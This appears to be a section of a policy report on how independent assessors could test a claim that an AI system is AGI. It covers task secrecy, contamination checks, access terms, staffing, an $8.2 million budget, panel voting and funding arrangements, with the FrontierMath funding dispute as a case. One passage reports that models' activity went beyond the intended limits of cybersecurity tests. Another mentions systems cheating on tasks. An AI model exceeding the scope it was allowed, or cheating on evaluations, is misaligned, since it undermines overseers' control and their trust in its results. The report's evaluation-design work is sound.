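Practice tasks are also useful for elicitation. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), suggests using two to five tasks for exploration and, as a rule of thumb, 70–80% of the set for improving prompts and settings and the remaining 20–30% for the final result. With 1,000 tasks, that leaves at most 300 for the final result. An AGI assessor should reserve more, because the result may be close and take more tasks to settle.

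Once a task has gone to a developer's server, the assessor should treat it as used. Repeated attempts during the same assessment are fine if the model stays the same, but testing its successor requires new tasks. A convincing result for a system just above its pass mark can require more than 450 tasks, so four rounds of testing could use more than 1,800. If each takes a professional seven hours, as in GDPval, producing the human work for comparison would take more than 12,600 hours.

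New tasks may also be easier or harder than the old ones. The assessor can check by running several open-weight models on both sets, using its own computers so that no developer sees the questions.

### Checking whether a system has seen the tasks

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends testing whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. For example, an assessor could show a system the first half of a bookkeeping task and ask it to continue. If the system names an invented supplier that appears only in the second half, it has almost certainly seen the task before.

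Comparing a system's scores on old and new tasks can reveal exposure to the old ones, even when the system can't recite them. Suppose people average 75% on both 200 old tasks and 200 new ones, while the system scores 85% on the old tasks and 70% on the new. The 15-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 23 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The assessor should then base the verdict on the new tasks.

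An assessor can use a decoy to test whether a developer has kept its promise not to train on the test tasks. The assessor includes a random eight-digit account number in a task and sends that version to only one developer. If that developer's next model can complete the number from the surrounding text, the developer probably trained on the task. If the model can't, the developer may still have trained on it, because a model can learn from a text without memorising every detail.

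A system with internet access can also find answers during the test. The assessor should disconnect it from the internet when a task doesn't require access, and otherwise record its searches. None of these checks can prove that a task was new to the system, so the assessor still needs to keep the tests secret.

### Testing the system the claim is about

Developers can change a system's instructions, tools or memory without changing the model's name. Brundage and colleagues also warn about changes to filters and to the software that sends different questions to different models. A developer that wanted a favorable result could also give assessors a version that uses much more computing power per answer than the one customers get.

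In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute considered doing most of its tests on "proxy" models, which are similar to the final model and available earlier. It said that how to define "similar" was still an open question. Proxies are useful for practice, but the assessor should run the final tests on the system named in the claim.

The company that runs a model can also affect its performance, for example by storing the model's numbers less precisely to save money or by limiting how much text the model can read at once. The international guidance recommends recording the model's version and provider, and comparing some early results with published scores to see whether something is wrong.

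AAL-2 auditors would develop statistical signatures to check that two models are the same. For instance, an assessor could ask the tested model and the public one for a random word 1,000 times each and compare how often each word appears. A clear difference would show that the models or their settings differ, but a match wouldn't prove that they were identical.

The system also has to stay fixed during testing. To check for changes, the assessor can repeat a set of practice tasks at the beginning, middle and end. This detects only large changes, because with 200 tasks and a success rate near 80%, chance alone could change the score by as much as eight points. The assessor therefore needs a written promise that the developer won't alter the system.

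"Fixed" needs a careful definition if the system can learn. The developer shouldn't change the model, instructions or tools, but the system should be allowed to form memories during a test of learning. The assessor can save a copy of the system's starting state and restore it for each new trial.

### A minimum access agreement

These terms would cover an assessment of one named system at roughly AAL-2. Publication rights need separate terms.

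| Item | Minimum term |
|---|---|
| Version | A named version with its settings, instructions and tools listed; no changes during testing; the same model with fewer safeguards, visible reasoning and fine-tuning |
| Information | The developer's own test results, its advice on elicitation, and a search of the training data for the test tasks, run after the final test |
| Duration | 12 weeks with the system, plus time for grading |
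| Computing budget | Three attempts at every task at the chosen effort level, and extra for trying larger budgets |
| Test data | No storing, reading or training on questions or answers without written permission |
| Security | Named staff, isolated test computers, and a right for either side to stop a test that goes beyond its limits |
| Repeat tests | Access to the same version for a year, for this assessor or another, with new tasks |

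Twelve weeks of access is longer than the EU code's 20 business days because some general abilities take time to test. Testing whether a system retains information for two months takes at least two months. Grading can continue after access ends because the assessor already has the system's answers.

Assessors need a large computing budget because they can miss an ability if they test with a small one. In cybersecurity tests by the UK institute, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a result as a lower bound. At retail prices, three runs of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3's private games, at maximum effort with OpenAI's harness, would cost about $52,000. One attempt at all 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index could cost another $36,000 at $150 per project.

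Developers need to protect information about their systems, and assessors need to protect their tests. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that assessors should show they can keep information secure before they receive access. The UK institute gives each company and each test a code name, and shares details only with staff who need them. The system itself may also pose a risk. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testers had reported incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended limits of cybersecurity tests. An AGI assessment that gives a system tools and lets it act freely for days carries some of the same risk.

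The right to repeat tests lets another team check a disputed result. This right is of little use if the developer has replaced the model, so the developer should keep the tested version running or store a copy that can be restored. The developer should also keep the instructions and tools used with the model, because the model may perform differently without them.

The agreement should also specify what happens if the developer breaks a term. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. In an AGI assessment, which conclusion is unfavourable depends on what the developer wants. If a developer claims AGI but won't let the assessor confirm which system is running, the verdict should be "not established". If it denies having AGI and refuses access to its internal models, the assessor shouldn't endorse the denial.

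## Who does the work: roles, numbers and cost

Before the twelve weeks of access to the system begin, the assessor needs people to write the tasks and test human volunteers on them. Afterwards, experts have to grade thousands of answers. One plausible plan requires 18 staff, a few hundred part-time experts and a panel of seven, and costs about $8 million.

### The roles

| Role | Main work | What goes wrong without it |
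|---|---|---|
| Project lead | Keeps the definition, tests and schedule consistent | Each team tests a slightly different claim |
| Specialists in mental testing | Design cognitive tasks and check what they measure | A reading problem looks like poor attention |
| Statisticians | Set sample sizes and draft the decision rule | Chance differences decide the verdict |
| Engineers | Build the harness and elicit the system's best performance | A capable system fails because of faulty software |
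| Human-study staff | Recruit, pay and supervise volunteers | Careless or AI-written answers distort the human baseline |
| Work experts | Write tasks from their own occupations and judge the results | Attractive but unusable work passes |
| Security and access staff | Deal with the developer and protect both sides' secrets | Test questions leak, or the system acts outside the test |
| Deciding panel | Approves the rule, settles disputes and gives the verdict | The people who built the tests judge their own work |

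Even a small team may need different people for mental testing and statistics. A statistician who finds that scores on six attention tasks rise and fall together may not notice that all six also involve long, confusing sentences. A psychologist would probably notice, but might not know how many volunteers it takes to measure the 95th percentile.

Engineers usually form the largest group. At least one of them should rerun part of the assessment using only the written instructions, because if a teammate can't reproduce a result, an assessor elsewhere probably can't either.

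An AGI assessment also needs a coordinator, because a delay in recruiting volunteers can hold up everything that depends on the human baseline. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a British government job advertisement from August 2026, describes someone with the necessary skills, who turns broad research questions into milestones, finds technical problems early and recommends stopping work that isn't succeeding.

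The US government's evaluation centre has one team that tests models and another that manages agreements with developers, according to its careers page (NIST, 2026). Separating the two is sensible because someone who needs a developer's goodwill may hesitate to give its system a low grade.

### Staff and budgets of existing evaluators

Existing evaluators mostly test for dangers, but their figures give some idea of what sustained testing requires. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI*, a June 2026 advertisement, puts its staff at about 200, more than 100 of them technical. The rest work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives a total of roughly 100, which may cover only the technical staff. Two people lead the institute as equals: a chief research officer responsible for the science, and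 a director responsible for policy, national security and operations.

The AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. That is about £330,000 for each member of staff, but it also has to cover research and grants. In October, HM Treasury promised the institute another £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching its technical staff (*Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). An AGI assessment would need the same engineers as the institute's existing work.

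The American centre is much smaller. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but the think tank IFP puts its operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little. NIST, its parent agency, plans to increase the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. A bill that a House committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising this to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

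The centre also has trouble keeping leaders. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it lost one director within days in April and the next after a few months. Its testing and partnerships teams weren't hiring in September. In November the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director. If an AGI assessor lost its project lead halfway through an evaluation, it might also lose the only person who remembered why the team had made each choice.

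The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. By January 2026 it had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The $13 million target is about $464,000 per person per year, close to the UK institute's average of roughly $440,000. But AVERI develops audit standards and doesn't conduct audits, so its budget omits most of the cost of testing.

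Headcounts can also understate the work behind a result, because METR and ARC Prize pay outsiders to attempt their tasks and Epoch AI uses some scores from other organisations.

New assessors can save money on software by using Inspect, a program for running evaluations that the UK institute gives away. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use it. However, a fault in shared software could give several assessors the same wrong answer, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

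### The shortage of qualified people

Assessors want to hire the same people as developers, who can pay far more. Most offers at the UK's AI Security Institute are between £65,000 and £145,000, and The Star reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages for what some call a "tour of duty". The institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement offers more, at £230,000 to £240,000, while the director, who has equal rank, gets at most £162,500. In the United States, federal pay scales stop at around $250,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*.

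Governments also tend to hire slowly. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) says leading AI specialists normally expect to start work one week after applying. The Commission therefore let the UK institute fill some technical jobs without open competition, provided candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews.

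Many such appointments are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing approved for 24 months. A team of 12 engineers on 24-month appointments with evenly spaced start dates would lose one engineer every two months. Short appointments are less of a problem for a single assessment, as long as none of them ends during testing.

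Assessors can also take staff on secondment. The UK institute's parent department uses significant numbers of secondees, according to DSIT's *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024*, and NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers. A university psychologist could join an AGI assessment this way for six months. An engineer on loan from a developer would be testing either their employer's system or a competitor's, so the assessor should use these engineers only as advisers.

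Security checks exclude some candidates. The UK institute's programme manager must normally have lived in the country for five years, and GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes how clearance rules can stop experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. An AGI assessor can often avoid this problem. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that even much of the work on biological risks needs no clearance. For tests of bookkeeping or memory, a background check and a confidentiality agreement should normally be enough.

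A developer's former employees are useful to an evaluation because they know how to get the best from its models, but they may own its shares or hope to return. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, but these would worsen the staff shortage. A reasonable compromise is to let former employees help with elicitation but not grade their old employer's system or vote on it.

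No single organisation needs to employ every kind of expert. Brundage suggested to Kahn that audit teams could combine people from an accounting firm, a cybersecurity firm, a safety nonprofit and a university. An AGI assessment would need fewer security testers and more psychologists, nurses and surveyors.

Thurnherr and colleagues compare several ways for a government institute to develop evaluations. An institute that does everything itself protects secrets and independence but needs a lot of resources. Working with contractors adds expertise but requires more coordination. Grants let outsiders experiment but give the institute less control over quality. An AGI assessor could use all three. Its staff would control the harness and the final test items, contractors would write and grade work tasks, and grant-holders would develop new kinds of test well before they were needed.

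Commissioners may also find it hard to know who is qualified. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* calls for an agreed list of skills, regular checks of competence, public registers and disciplinary procedures. Until these exist, a commissioner can set a practical test, such as giving each candidate team an open-weight model, a harness with three deliberate faults, and a week to report what the model can do. A team that finds none of the faults would probably miss real ones too.

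### Using AI to run and grade tests

AI can do some of this work, such as writing test software, running tasks overnight and searching records of a system's actions for signs of cheating. People still need to check a sample of its work, because an automated judge can err in one direction, as the one for the Remote Labor Index did.

An assessment might produce 3,000 records that would each take a person ten minutes to read, or 500 hours in total. If an AI reviewer flags 300 of them as suspicious, people could read those and a random 5% of the other 2,700 in about 73 hours. If they find three cases of cheating among the 135 random records, the AI has probably missed about 60 in total, and the assessor should either improve the AI reviewer or have people read more records.

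The model under assessment shouldn't be the reviewer, because it may have the same blind spots when checking work as when doing it. If the reviewer is a competitor's model, the developer could say that it favours the competitor's style. The assessor can use two reviewer models from different companies and send their disagreements to a person.

### Choosing the panel that decides

A fixed decision rule leaves some questions open, such as whether a task was faulty, whether a shortcut counted as cheating and whether the evidence supports the final wording. A panel separate from the testing staff should settle them. OpenAI and Microsoft promised such a panel but never disclosed its members or how the companies would choose them.

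A panel of seven might include one specialist each in mental testing, machine learning, statistics and the study of work, plus an experienced employer, a philosopher and a lawyer. The machine-learning specialist can explain how a harness affects a score, and the employer can judge whether the system's work would be usable.

Nearly everyone qualified to serve on the panel already has an opinion about AGI, so excluding people who have one would rule out much of the available expertise. It is better to balance the members' opinions and publish them. The panel could include two people who have argued that current systems are AGI or close to it, two who have argued the opposite, and three who haven't taken a public position.

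Before testing, each candidate for the panel should write down which results would change their mind. Someone who says that no behaviour could demonstrate general intelligence, or who thinks the question is already settled in the system's favour, can give evidence to the panel but shouldn't vote, because the results couldn't change their mind. Committed theorists also warrant caution because, in Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting, experts who explained events with one big idea generally forecast worse than those who drew on many.

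**Procedure.** If members begin by discussing the evidence together, a confident or famous member can sway the others. The Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, avoids this by collecting written judgements separately and circulating the reasons without names before members revise their answers. A panel could do this first, then meet to discuss the remaining disagreements and vote again in private.

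Roger Cooke's "classical model" goes further and weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers. Researchers have used it to estimate the risks of volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents. In most comparisons, it has done better than giving every expert equal weight, though its advantage shrinks on questions that weren't used to set the weights.

An assessor could ask panel members to predict ten scores that other AI systems have already achieved on the private tests, giving a range they are 90% sure contains each score. A well-calibrated expert would have less than a 0.2% chance of giving ranges that contain five or fewer of the scores. If someone does that badly, their answers should count for less on similar questions of fact, such as how well a system would do on new tasks. Forecasting skill gives nobody special authority over what "AGI" should mean, so votes on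 definitions should count equally.

There are few panels on AI capability to learn from. Q16 PBC's *Volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment of frontier AI capability* invites experts to complete a short questionnaire each quarter, which may take a few hours, and excludes employees of the companies being assessed. A few hours is enough time to track expert opinion, but not to review the evidence for a contested verdict.

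If panel members judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, a majority is right 78% of the time with three members, 87% with seven and 95% with fifteen. In practice, members read the same evidence, so their errors overlap and adding members improves accuracy less than this. If a flaw in the tests misled all of them, fifteen members would do no better than one. Seven is a reasonable compromise because it allows several disciplines and still lets everyone speak at length.

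The voting rule can also allow for "not established". These figures use the same assumptions for a panel of seven.

| Votes needed for either verdict | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Five | 65% | 3% | 32% |
| Six | 33% | 0.4% | 67% |

Requiring five votes cuts wrong verdicts by more than three-quarters but leaves about a third of cases undecided. This is worthwhile if billions of dollars depend on the answer and the contract covers an undecided result. If somebody must act even without a verdict, requiring four votes is better.

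Members who disagree with the verdict should write their own reasons, and the assessor should publish them with it. A dissent can show whether the members disagreed about the evidence or only about the definition of AGI. If two members accept every test result but think AGI requires physical skills, a reader who cares only about office work can set their objection aside. If they think the system had already seen the test questions, their objection should concern every reader.

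### An illustrative budget

This plan covers a one-year assessment of one named system, including 12 weeks of access. The staff numbers are assumptions.

| Staff | People | Months each | Person-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project lead | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Programme manager | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Specialists in mental testing | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Statisticians | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Engineers | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| Human-study staff | 3 | 6 | 18 |
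| Editors of work tasks | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| Security and access staff | 2 | 9 | 18 |
| **Total** | **18** | | **159** |

The plan totals 13.25 person-years and assumes each costs $300,000, including pension, taxes and office space. For comparison, the UK institute spends about $223,000 on pay and pension contributions for someone on its top standard salary.

**Work experts.** The plan uses 450 new tasks. It assumes that a professional needs three hours to write each task and seven to do it, the average for GDPval. A second professional does 100 of the tasks, to show how often judges would accept another person's work. The system attempts every task three times. Three experts compare each attempt with the original professional's work, and each expert is assumed to need 90 minutes per attempt. They judge the second professionals' work in the same way. All of this work takes 11,725 hours, more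 than half of them for grading. If each expert works 40 hours, the assessor needs about 290 of them. The assumed average rate is $80 an hour.

**Volunteers.** For the cognitive tests, 1,000 adults attend four 90-minute sessions each. The plan assumes they receive ARC Prize's basic rate of $115 per session, including any bonus. Another 500 people play unfamiliar games for one session at ARC Prize's full rate, which is $115 plus $5 for each completed game. If they attempt nine games and complete 42% of them, as people did on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, they earn about $134 each. The plan assumes that recruitment, rooms and supervision add 50% to these payments.

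**Computing.** The twelve GPT-6 Astra runs that ARC Prize published, at six effort levels with each of two harnesses, cost $358,503 in total. The plan assumes the same prices for a new system and a new set of games. Two more runs at maximum effort with each harness add $86,860 and let the assessor see how much the main results vary. The plan also assumes a cost of $40 for each of the 1,350 attempts at work tasks, and allows $200,000 for cognitive tests, practice and trials with larger computing budgets.

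| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Core staff | 13.25 person-years at $300,000 | $3,975,000 |
| Work experts | 11,725 hours at $80 | $938,000 |
| Volunteers | 4,500 sessions, plus 50% | $790,000 |
| Computing | Games, work tasks and allowance | $699,000 |
| Panel | Seven members, 25 days each at an assumed $1,500 a day | $263,000 |
| Isolated test computers and software | Assumed allowance | $200,000 |
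| Contingency | Assumed 20% | $1,373,000 |
| **Total** | | **$8,238,000** |

Staff is the least certain of the large costs. At AVERI's average of about $464,000 per person-year, the total would rise to about $10.85 million. Paying experts $150 an hour, which some lawyers and doctors would consider low, would add nearly $1 million.

The evaluation could cost less, but each saving would lose some information. Testing 400 adults instead of 1,000 on the cognitive tasks would save $414,000 before contingency but widen the margin of error near the median from 3 percentile points to 5. Running the games only at maximum effort, three times with each harness, would save $315,000 but wouldn't show how performance depends on effort. Grading one attempt at each work task instead of three would save $324,000 but provide less information about the system's consistency.

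The plan costs $8.2 million, far more than the minimum of about $1 million that Brundage and colleagues give for an AAL-2 audit, mainly because it includes a large human comparison and hundreds of new work tasks. It would use more than four-fifths of the American centre's $10 million appropriation, or about 9% of the UK institute's annual funding. It would have been less than one day's payments under the revenue share between Microsoft and OpenAI that depended on the AGI verdict.

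A commissioner with only $1 million could pay for a review of the developer's own evidence instead. Four people working for six months, with the same panel, would cost about $863,000 at these rates. They could check the developer's statistics, read records of its tests and question its staff, but they couldn't run their own tests.

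## Who appoints, pays and protects the assessors

The illustrative assessment would cost $8.2 million. The developer is the obvious one to pay because it has the money and already controls access to the system, but it also has the most to gain from influencing the verdict. Any assessor can call itself independent, so whoever commissions the assessment has to check the assessor's contract, its accounts and its staff's financial interests.

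### Six parts of independence

A developer that appoints its own assessor can choose one who is likely to agree with it. The commissioner should therefore publish who chose the assessor, who else was on the shortlist, and who can dismiss the assessor before the work ends.

An assessor's pay should not depend on its verdict. Brundage and colleagues point out that a fixed fee isn't enough, because an assessor may still expect a favourable verdict to bring it more work. They note that auditors in other fields typically treat a client as a threat to their independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their annual fees. An assessor would need yearly revenue of about $55 million to keep an $8.2 million assessment below 15%, which would probably rule out most specialised AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher threshold.

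A developer that controls access can quietly punish an assessor by leaving them out of the tests of its next model, without having to dismiss anyone. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, suggest putting several years of funding and access into one agreement, so that a company can't withdraw either unnoticed.

The assessor should also control the methods. The developer can advise on elicitation, but if it chooses the tests or the pass mark, the assessor is only checking whether the system meets the developer's own standard.

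Assessors can let the developer review a draft and still be free to publish. The developer may find a factual error, or a trade secret that has no bearing on the verdict. The contract could give it ten working days to comment, after which the assessor publishes the report with any objections attached. The developer shouldn't be able to veto the report or choose its publication date, because a two-month delay may be enough for it to close a funding round.

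The staff shouldn't have a financial stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and have everyone else disclose theirs. Former employees of private AI companies often can't sell their shares quickly, so a complete ban would exclude many of them. Shares in rival companies also matter in an AGI assessment, because someone who owns a lot of Google stock might lose money if OpenAI's claim to AGI succeeded.

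An assessor that does well on five of these parts can still fail badly on the sixth, as a dispute over a mathematics benchmark showed.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of original, very difficult mathematics problems. It kept the problems unpublished so that AI companies couldn't train on them. The mathematicians who wrote them signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch AI told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in online editors.

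Epoch AI did not announce that OpenAI was paying for its FrontierMath benchmark. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed a FrontierMath score of about 25%, far above earlier models' scores. The same day, Epoch AI thanked OpenAI in a new version of its paper for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not mention that OpenAI had most of the answers.

A forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the contributing mathematicians hadn't known about the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, from January 2025, set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the questions and solutions for all but 50, for which it would receive only the questions. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to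 anyone else.

Epoch AI also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the November launch but received permission only in time for the o3 announcement. The contract allowed it to tell contributors that an unnamed AI company was sponsoring the work, but it told only some of them. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called this a mistake and wrote that the group should have made openness with its contributors non-negotiable.

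OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was verbal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Commenters on the forum post pointed out that even under a written promise, OpenAI could have tested many experimental models on the problems and kept whichever changes raised the score, without training on any of the problems. The commenters offered no evidence that it had, but outsiders had no way to check.

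Besiroglu said the 50 reserved problems let Epoch AI verify results independently, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that the group was still developing the set and couldn't vouch for OpenAI's 25% score until it had finished.

*OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes Epoch AI's suggestion that the two tests may have used different sets of problems, one with 180 and the other with 290. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, said that every released version was smaller than the one it had tested. These are ordinary reasons for two scores to differ, and the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, but the explanations were harder to accept because OpenAI had owned the test and kept quiet about it.

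Epoch AI has since changed its practice. On its *Funders* page, it lists its main donors and its contracts with companies, and commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. It also discloses there that it invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Before taking on a partner, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. It still works for developers, and its 2026 contracts include an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI and an evaluation for Google DeepMind.

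The benchmark's page now states that OpenAI paid for it and has exclusive access to part of it. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, so errors had affected 42% of the benchmark. Secrecy probably delayed the discovery of these errors, though it didn't cause them, because few outside mathematicians could read the problems. An assessor who keeps test items private should pay independent experts to check them before anyone relies on the scores.

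### Five ways to appoint and pay assessors

A developer can hire its own assessor, or a nonprofit or government institute can do the work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a fund that would collect money from several developers and choose the assessors itself. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a permanent testing body in July 2026. Neither the fund nor the testing body exists, so their entries in this table describe what is intended.

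| | Developer hires | Nonprofit | Government institute | Pooled fund | Hassabis's body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Developer | Nonprofit offers; developer agrees | Government | Fund | Permanent body with its own board |
| Payment | Developer | Donors, sometimes developers | Taxpayers | Mostly developers, jointly | Mostly developers, jointly |
| Access | Developer can end it | Developer can end it | Mostly voluntary | Not settled | Voluntary, later a condition of US release |
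| Methods | Negotiated | Nonprofit | Institute | Assessor, from an approved list | Body, at first in consultation with developers |
| Publication | Depends on contract | Depends on access agreement | Government may withhold results | Not settled | Not settled |
| Staff stakes | Depends on contract | Nonprofit's own rules | Civil service rules | Fund's eligibility rules | Not settled |

**Assessors hired by the developer** can start quickly. They need only one contract, and the developer has a reason to help because it is paying for the result. In a White House accord signed on 29 September 2026, six American companies promised to hire outside safety auditors and have their boards review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that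 each company must hire its auditor by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary and set no date for finishing an audit.

Nguyen and colleagues compare this model to credit ratings, where companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. That arrangement helped destroy trust in ratings during the 2008 financial crisis. An agency that gave a low rating risked losing the customer to a competitor. An AGI assessor in the same position would have to worry about its next contract when deciding a close case.

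**Nonprofits** can choose their own questions, and donors rarely have a product to sell, but a nonprofit may depend on one donor as heavily as a firm depends on one client. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave about 96% of the money in the donations whose amounts Epoch AI lists. Nonprofits also depend on developers for access, usually for one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement, so they can lose access to the next release after a critical report, even if they have never taken money from the developer.

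**Government institutes** don't need a developer's money and can handle secret information. A legislature could also give them a right of access that no nonprofit could enforce. Brundage and colleagues still prefer private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to keep experts and partly to avoid giving one institution all the power over AI oversight.

Political pressure is the more serious problem for an AGI verdict. The US evaluation centre lost two directors in 2026. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced the first, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The second, Chris Fall, resigned while agencies were fighting over control of AI policy. Former employment at a developer is a legitimate concern, but a published rule would deal with it better than a decision about one person.

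The same government can punish a developer. In June 2026, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. A developer that fears such an order may tell a government tester as little as possible. It would help to give directors fixed terms, impose a legal duty to publish, and bar ministers from seeing the verdict before the public does.

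With **a pooled fund**, developers would not pay their assessors directly. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate would be $10 million to $50 million for the largest companies. Even $10 million would cover the illustrative AGI assessment. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set eligibility rules and rotate assessors. Assessors would have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

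The best evidence for this model comes from pollution audits. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and three co-authors let some factories keep hiring their own auditors. The other factories, chosen at random, got auditors they hadn't picked. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much of the improvement came from the pooled payment. But the results suggest that an AI fund should also pay someone to repeat a sample of each assessor's tests.

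The fund's main weakness is that companies could stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie would start it through the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. The Forum has the contacts and the money, but using it would give the developers influence over the rules from the beginning. Having companies pay several years' contributions in advance would make it more expensive for them to leave after an unwelcome verdict.

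### The Hassabis proposal

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis models his proposed AI body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should form the majority.

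At first, developers would volunteer their most advanced models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The testing body would consult developers about its early tests but would eventually write its own and keep them private.

At its best, this arrangement would have enough money for expert staff and large-scale computing, and a public agency would oversee it. If testing became compulsory, it would solve the access problem better than the other four, because a developer that withheld a model to punish the body would lose its American customers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and OpenAI's Sam Altman called it "thoughtful".

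Kahn collects evidence that FINRA has been too lenient with the firms that pay for it. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. A former head of enforcement has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules.

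An independent majority on the board may not prevent this. Public members already outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but Nguyen and colleagues describe a worry about "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. Nguyen and colleagues would use industry money for shared testing equipment and keep it away from the people who define what counts as safe or tested. That division would suit AGI well. Developers could pay for computing and human volunteers, while public or charitable money paid for choosing the definition of AGI and the pass mark.

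Others object that the tests would be voluntary at first. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wants a precise timetable for making them compulsory, and independent audits of whether companies meet the body's standards. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports a different fear of capture, that large companies with many lawyers would handle certification easily while start-ups and open-source developers would struggle.

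The administration considered a similar plan in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order circulated inside the government, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that it went no further.

Even if the body existed, it wouldn't necessarily assess AGI. Its tests would look for dangers such as help with cyberattacks, and 30 days is much shorter than the 12 weeks of access in the minimum agreement. But it would use general benchmarks to decide which models count as "Frontier-class", so it would have some of the staff and data needed to assess AGI.

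### What reform achieved in financial auditing

Accountants have faced the same problem for much longer. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work, including consulting. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit. It also limited the partner in charge of an audit to five years in the role and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors' work.

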